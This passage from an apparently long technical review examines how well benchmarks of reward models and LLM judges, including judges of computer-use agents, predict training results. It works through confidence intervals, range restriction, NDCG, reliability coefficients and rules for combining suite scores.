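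They attribute it to the agent's text. When they removed the reasoning and actions from the record, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges received altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. This shows that judges rely heavily on the text, but also that it helps them. Changing only the agent's closing statement would test more directly whether false claims mislead them.

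More screenshots didn't help either, as accuracy showed no trend when the number rose from one to sixteen. Wan and colleagues found that their judge got worse as they added screenshots from the same run, even though they always included the decisive one. In OSReward, an extra screenshot might supply missing evidence or distract from what is already there, so the two effects may cancel out.

Researchers can also train a judge to work without the agent's text. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge runs from only the video frames and the instruction. It reached 84.7% accuracy on their own test, higher than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

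The record of an agent's run can be too large for some judges to process. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) requires judges to assess every step of a run, which can mean sending hundreds of screenshots in one request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle these requests, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors.

### More reasoning, and more judges

Letting a judge reason for longer raised accuracy a little. Sun and colleagues report gains of 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.9 for Qwen3.5-397B, 0.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. They conclude that reasoning helps strong judges least.

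The comparison is uneven, though, because the Qwen models went from no reasoning to some, while the Claude models went from one high setting to an even higher one. GPT-5.5 gained 1.4 points between its medium and highest settings, more than the weaker Qwen3.5-397B did. Qwen3-VL-8B's gain amounts to nearly 30 runs, but the other differences amount to only 4 to 14 runs, so they don't establish a pattern among the stronger judges.

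Combining judges gave a similarly small improvement. A majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by about a point, because strong judges tend to fail on the same runs. On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool was right, but with only two possible verdicts, at least one judge is right whenever they disagree.

### Differences between platforms

On the hard runs, judges were most accurate on mobile and least accurate on Windows. On three older benchmarks, judges' agreement with the benchmarks' own checking programs approached 90% on mobile and was within about six points of that on the web, but even the best judges disagreed with the programs on roughly a quarter of desktop runs.

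Length may explain part of this, since mobile runs take around a dozen steps and desktop runs can take a hundred. On OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, the judges' agreement with the programs fell from 76% to 57% once runs passed 16 steps. The programs also make mistakes. On another benchmark, Wan and colleagues had people re-check 71 runs on which a program and an AI judge disagreed, without telling them which verdict came from which. The people agreed with the judge more often than with the program, so the desktop figures probably understate the judges' accuracy.

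### Training agents with the judges' verdicts

Sun and colleagues call 90% accuracy a common working threshold for a judge used in training, but they did not train an agent with any of their judges. Cost would also limit the choice of judge, since a modest training run needs about 51,200 verdicts, which they price at $4,000 with Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B.

Wan and colleagues ran the direct test with a different set of judges. They used GRPO to train two agents on tasks in a browser, a slide editor and an operating system, with rewards from either OSWorld's checking programs or one of three judges. In the table, F1 combines precision with the share of successes recognised. The last three columns give the percentage of held-out tasks that the trained agents completed.

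| Source of the reward | F1 on AgentRewardBench | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | 76.6 | 28.0 | 31.6 | 29.8 |
| Checking programs | 67.1 | 22.9 | 30.2 | 26.5 |
| CUAJudge | 62.6 | 24.5 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| OS-Themis | 53.6 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 24.1 |

Ranking by F1 gives the same order as ranking by average result, which is encouraging for benchmarks of this kind. However, CUAJudge scored nine points higher than OS-Themis in F1 but was only 0.7 points ahead in training, less than the standard error of 1.15. The programs behind the F1 of 67.1 also check different tasks from the ones used in training.

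SeekJudge's developers ran the comparison. Their judge gives graded scores for the run and its steps, while the other two give only pass or fail. SeekJudge still beat the checking programs (35.9% against 30.4%) in the one setting where it was also limited to pass or fail. Each part of the experiment had only 12 to 24 test tasks, so it would be valuable for another team to repeat it with more judges.

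### Answers for a particular user

Success in the agent tests doesn't depend on who requested the task, but *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests individual users' preferences. Its 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that also includes each user's earlier questions and a list of points the user wanted covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, with instructions to cover those points in the preferred answer and avoid them in the rejected one. In one example, a user with a problem at work wants advice on talking to a supervisor, and the rejected answer gives technical advice instead.

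Human raters scored the preferred answers between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 on how well they addressed the user's points, and the rejected ones between 1.4 and 1.5. The rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, although Ma and colleagues say the answers differ only in how they address the user's points. A reward model can therefore often choose correctly without knowing anything about the user.

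The benchmark's main test leaves out the user's history. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 72% to 76% across the three subject areas, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67% to 74%. When Gemini received the user's actual list of points, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%, so the gap mostly reflects missing information. Adding the raw history lowered accuracy on average. Using the history to guess the user's points first generally restored accuracy, and often raised it above the original level. Each question belongs to one user, so the benchmark never tests whether a reward model would change its choice for someone else.

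### Six reward models and a high NDCG

Ma and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a policy with PPO, as Malik and colleagues had done for general tasks. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and a larger Qwen model graded the answers against each user's points. They report that benchmark accuracy strongly predicts these results, with Spearman correlations of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two rival benchmarks reached at most 0.09 and 0.14.

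These correlations are based on only six reward models. The table gives their average accuracy and the grades of the resulting answers, with ranks in brackets.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 (1) | 0.226 (1) | 0.333 (1) |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 (2) | 0.187 (5) | 0.142 (4) |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9 (3) | 0.190 (3) | 0.165 (3) |
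| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8 (4) | 0.190 (4) | 0.093 (5) |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 (5) | 0.179 (6) | 0.077 (6) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 (6) | 0.219 (2) | 0.329 (2) |

If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, the Spearman correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The squared rank differences add up to 26 for best-of-16 and 22 for PPO, which gives rank correlations of 0.257 and 0.371. A random ordering of the six models would do at least this well about one time in three for best-of-16 and one time in four for PPO. The Skywork 1B and 3B models have such close scores that weighting every question equally, instead of every subject area, swaps their ranks and lowers the correlations to 0.20 and 0.26.

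The paper gives confidence intervals of about three points for each model's accuracy and concludes that the rankings are robust. Those intervals depend on the number of questions, but the uncertainty in the correlation depends mainly on the number of reward models, which is six.

Agreement looks much stronger when measured by NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is 0.918 for best-of-16 and 0.927 for PPO. NDCG gives each model points for its true rank, reduces those points more the lower the benchmark places the model, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect order. With six models, the true best is worth 63 points and the others 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The benchmark correctly ranked InternLM2-7B first, which alone accounts for most of the total.

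NDCG would still be 0.90 if the winner were ranked first and the other five were in reverse order. If the other five were in random order, it would average 0.94, slightly more than the benchmark achieved. Among those five, the benchmark's ranking correlates negatively with the results, at -0.3 for best-of-16 and -0.1 for PPO. Finding the best model is useful, but a random guess would find it one time in six.

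The PPO results are also erratic. The training had no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and two of the six policies ended up worse than before training. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society questions. A different PPO setup might well produce a different ranking.

### Adding a suite to the evaluation

A developer of computer-use agents should still add a suite like OSReward, because text benchmarks don't show whether a judge accepts nearly every hard failure. The developer can use the suite to rule out such a judge without any study of correlations. To choose between two decent judges, a team would need evidence like Wan and colleagues' training runs, preferably for its own agents.

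Agreement between suites can't replace that evidence. InternLM2-1.8B came last of the six on Personalized RewardBench and scored 39.0 on RewardBench 2, against 84.1 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. Averaging the two benchmarks would put Skywork well ahead, yet InternLM2-1.8B gave better results in both of Ma and colleagues' practical tests.

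## How much the reported correlations can show, and how to combine scores

Most attempts to validate a reward model benchmark have used fewer than 20 reward models. With so few, chance can make a benchmark look much more or less predictive than it is, and the result also depends on which models the researchers picked. Some reliability statistics for LLM judges similarly depend on which answers the judge scored.

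### A confidence interval for a correlation

The usual method comes from the statistician Ronald Fisher. It first stretches the correlation $r$ onto a scale with no upper or lower limit:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

On this scale, a correlation measured on $n$ independent models has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. The 95% interval is $z$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted back to correlations.

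Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models. That gives a $z$ of 1.02 and a standard error of $1/\sqrt{6} = 0.41$, so the interval for $z$ runs from 0.22 to 1.82. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95, or from nearly useless to nearly perfect. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, and the interval for that is only 0.82 to 0.91.

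The table applies the same formula to the main validations. The intervals are rougher for the last two rows, which use Spearman correlations.

| Study and predictor | Reward models | How chosen | What was predicted | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | 113 | Very bad to very good, many trained by the team | Best-of-16 results | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
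| The same | 17 | All trained by the team, three of them on flipped preferences | Results after PPO | 0.72 | 0.37 to 0.89 |
| Frick and colleagues, PPE | 9 | Popular models with high RewardBench scores | Human votes after DPO | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, its own benchmark | 17 | Varied in base model, data and scores | Cultural tests after GRPO | Over 0.77 | Starts at 0.47 or higher |
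| The same, M-RewardBench | 17 | The same 17 | The same | Under 0.32 | Ends at 0.69 or lower |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy on PPE's votes | 7 | Four trained by the team, three existing | Results after reinforcement learning | 0.22 | -0.64 to 0.83 |
| The same, verdict and reasons both right | 7 | The same 7 | The same | 0.96 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
| Razin and colleagues, reward variance | 6 | Five imperfect models and one altered copy of the ground truth | Early gain in true reward | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.98 |
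| Shang and colleagues, harm-aware accuracy | 13 | RewardBench 2 scores from 31 to 84 | Gain for a 3-billion-parameter Llama | 0.29 | -0.31 to 0.73 |
| Ma and colleagues, Personalized RewardBench | 6 | Two public series | Results after PPO | 0.37 | -0.63 to 0.91 |

Most of the ten intervals overlap, and four include zero. The correlations therefore can't show that PPE (0.77) predicts training results better than Personalized RewardBench (0.37). The two studies also predicted different outcomes.

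The intervals also don't account for how researchers chose which correlation to report. Frick and colleagues compared seven metrics in seven categories of votes, as well as several metrics of correctness. With nine models, a single useless metric would reach a correlation of 0.77 less than 1% of the time, but the best of 20 independent useless metrics would reach it about one time in seven. This selection is a bigger concern for the 0.80 they got by focusing on each model's weaker categories than for their main result, which uses accuracy, the metric most people would have tried first.

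### Reward models that are not independent

Fisher's formula treats every model as independent evidence, which makes the interval for 0.87 too narrow. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, and many of the 113 come from that set. They used roughly 20 combinations of base model and preference data, and varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the random seed. Two models that differ only in their seed provide little more evidence than one. If the 113 provided only as much evidence as 30 independent models, the correlation would still be strong, but its interval would widen to 0.74 to 0.94.

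Gevers and Daelemans (2026) offer better ways to handle this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a study of ordinary language models. They used 23 models from six families to test whether scores on commonsense benchmarks predict results on eight related tasks. They recalculated each correlation after removing the influence of model size, family and general ability. They also checked whether predictions fitted to five families held for the sixth. Commonsense scores consistently helped predict results on only a few of the eight tasks.

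The same check on Malik and colleagues' PPO runs shows how badly a prediction can fail on a new model family. Fourteen of the 17 reward models came from the policy's own Tulu lineage. A straight line fitted to those 14 predicts scores of about 62 or 63 for the policies trained with the three Llama-based reward models, but the actual scores were 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. A reader couldn't infer an error that large from the correlation of 0.72 over all 17.

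### Range restriction

A correlation also falls when the models being compared are more alike. Their true differences shrink, but the benchmark's errors stay the same size. If $r$ is the correlation over a wide range of models, and $u$ is the spread of benchmark scores in a narrower group as a share of the original spread, the correlation in the narrower group should be

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

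Suppose a developer is choosing among good reward models whose scores have 30% of the original spread. A correlation of 0.87 then becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.87}{\sqrt{1 - 0.757 + 0.068}} \approx 0.47$$

If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.87 means the benchmark puts two randomly chosen models in the right order 84% of the time. At 0.47, it does so 66% of the time. Each correlation is correct for its own group, but this developer should use the second.

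The formula can be tested on the 17 PPO reward models, because removing the three trained on flipped preferences cuts the spread of benchmark scores to 36% of what it was. Across all 17, benchmark scores have a correlation of 0.91 with best-of-16 results. The formula predicts that this will fall to 0.63 after the removal, and it falls to 0.65. The correlation with PPO results starts at 0.72 and falls to -0.72, while the formula predicts 0.35.

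Range restriction can't explain that result, since the formula never turns a positive correlation negative. The negative sign comes mostly from the reward models that did not match the policy or its prompts. Among the nine matched models, the correlation is about -0.26, with an interval from -0.79 to 0.49. It is quite possible that the narrow range hides a weak positive relationship among these models.

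Range restriction probably explains part of the negative correlation between RewardBench and human votes in Frick and colleagues' experiment, which included only high-scoring models. If the true correlation in such a group were 0.3, a sample of nine models would show a negative correlation more than a fifth of the time. A strongly negative correlation would need another cause, such as contamination or the selection itself. If a reward model can enter a study either by scoring very well or by being popular for some other good reason, the lower-scoring entrants will tend to have strengths that the benchmark misses.

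A narrow range is less likely to explain the weak result for M-RewardBench, because the researchers picked those 17 reward models for their variety. The more likely reason is a mismatch between the benchmark's content and the cultural tests.

Lai and colleagues' weak correlations between reward model accuracy and training results come mostly from one model, rather than from the narrow range of accuracies. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, their seven reward models all had accuracies between about 73% and 76%, and the correlation was 0.37. One of them, RRM-32B, had a typical accuracy, but the policy trained with it became much worse. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.81 for HelpSteer3 and 0.65 for PPE, over almost the same range of accuracies. Six models are too few to trust either figure, but accuracy may have ranked most of these reward models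 reasonably well and failed to identify the one that made its policy much worse.

Lai and colleagues' alternative measure does detect the exception. It counts a verdict as right only if Gemini 3 Pro also finds that the stated reasons match those in a reference judgement. On PPE, 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 37% of Qwen3-14B's. The measure's correlation with training results was 0.96, or about 0.92 without RRM-32B. This is promising, but the team had trained two of the seven models specifically to give matching reasons, so the measure needs testing on other developers' models.

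### Reliability coefficients that describe the answers

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. The concept comes from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Like a correlation, reliability depends on how much the test-takers differ. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how these statistics can mislead researchers who apply them to a judge.

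Zhu wrote a checklist of ten claims for each of 15 science questions and assembled 210 short answers from those claims, so Zhu knew which claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged, yes or no, whether each answer contained each claim. On the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong.

One popular statistic, KR-20, measures whether the items on a test rank people consistently. Here the answers take the place of people and the claims take the place of items:

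$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

$K$ is the number of claims, $p_j$ is the share of answers marked as containing claim $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. If claims appeared in answers independently of one another, $s^2$ would equal the sum above it and KR-20 would be about 0, even with a perfect judge.

Zhu calculated KR-20 and two statistics for pass/fail decisions, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones. The pass mark was five claims.

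| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass/fail decisions that are correct | 0.928 | 1 |

A judge that never erred would also get 0.52, so this low value doesn't show that the judge is unreliable. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, not a probability of being right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list and counts chance variation in that sample as error. Both measures are higher for the real judge than for the perfect one.

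In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. With the most varied answers, raising the error rate from 0 to 5% lowered KR-20 by just 0.04. Mistakes can even raise KR-20 if the judge repeats them. If Haiku had made errors at the same rates but independently, KR-20 would have been about 0.47 instead of 0.52.

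Zhu would have teams publish four things instead of a bare coefficient:

- how many answers, questions and checklist items there were, and how much the answers varied
- each coefficient next to its value on error-free verdicts
- the dependability index under its own name, never compared with an accuracy
- how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, overall and for each checklist item

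Only the last of these describes the judge directly. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a team could start by rewriting those five items.

All this requires some answers with known verdicts. A team that has none can reword the judge's instructions and measure how much the scores change, but it needs more than a few wordings. In one of Zhu's simulations with three wordings, the estimated effect of rewording varied from run to run by as much as the effect itself.

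The mathematical argument holds for any judge, but Haiku's error rates may not apply elsewhere. The answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, which made the task easier than real grading. Counting the 30 answers with unusable output as errors lowers the share of correct pass/fail decisions from 92.8% to 79.5%.

### Combining scores from several suites

Even with precise scores, the winner can depend on how a developer combines them. In this invented example, four autoraters were scored on four suites of pairwise items. The weighted average is for a company whose work is 70% code and 10% each of the other three task types. Rank 1 is best, and bold marks the winner under each rule.

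| Autorater | Summaries | Chat | Code | Maths | Plain average | Weighted average | Lowest score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 97 | 81 | 78 | 67 | **80.8** | 79.1 | 67 | 2.25 |
| Q | 77 | 77 | 92 | 62 | 77.0 | **86.0** | 62 | 2.75 |
| R | 75 | 76 | 75 | 74 | 75.0 | 75.0 | **74** | 3.25 |
| S | 80 | 82 | 79 | 68 | 77.3 | 78.3 | 68 | **1.75** |

Each rule picks a different winner.

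P wins on the plain average because of its large lead on summaries. A plain average is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what the autorater will judge, but it gives every suite equal weight and treats a point as equivalent on each. Suites with different scores for random guessing therefore need rescaling before averaging.

Weighting by intended use fixes the first problem. Q becomes the best choice once code makes up more than about 41% of the work, if the rest is spread evenly across the other domains. The weights should reflect each domain's share of the work rather than be fitted to past training results, because with six domains and 17 related reward models, a fit would mostly capture noise.

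Ranking the four autoraters by their lowest score puts R first, as it has no weak suite. However, maths is the lowest score for all four, so this rule ranks them on maths alone. If an easier maths suite gave each autorater 20 more points, R would drop from first to last and S would come first. On RewardBench 2, all 21 models in the main results table score lowest on Precise Instruction Following, so the rule would rank them on that domain's 160 prompts and ignore the other five domains. Frick and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each category before taking the lowest score, but a model's lowest score then depends on which other models are in the comparison.

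Average rank has that drawback too, and it ignores the size of every lead. S beats P on three suites by one point each and loses on summaries by 17. Suppose we add three more autoraters that all score between 80 and 97 on summaries and below all the others on the other suites. S's average rank worsens to 2.5 and P moves ahead, although neither's scores have changed. Public leaderboards are vulnerable to this because developers often submit several similar models at once.

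Without combining the four suite scores, a developer can't pick an overall winner but can see that none of the four autoraters is worse than another on every suite, so none can be ruled out without knowing the task. The developer can also reject any autorater that scores below a minimum on a suite that matters, then weight the remaining autoraters' scores by use. If the coding company needed at least 65 on maths, Q would be out and P would beat S by 79.1 to 78.3. A gap that small could easily be noise, so the company would do better to try both on its own code.
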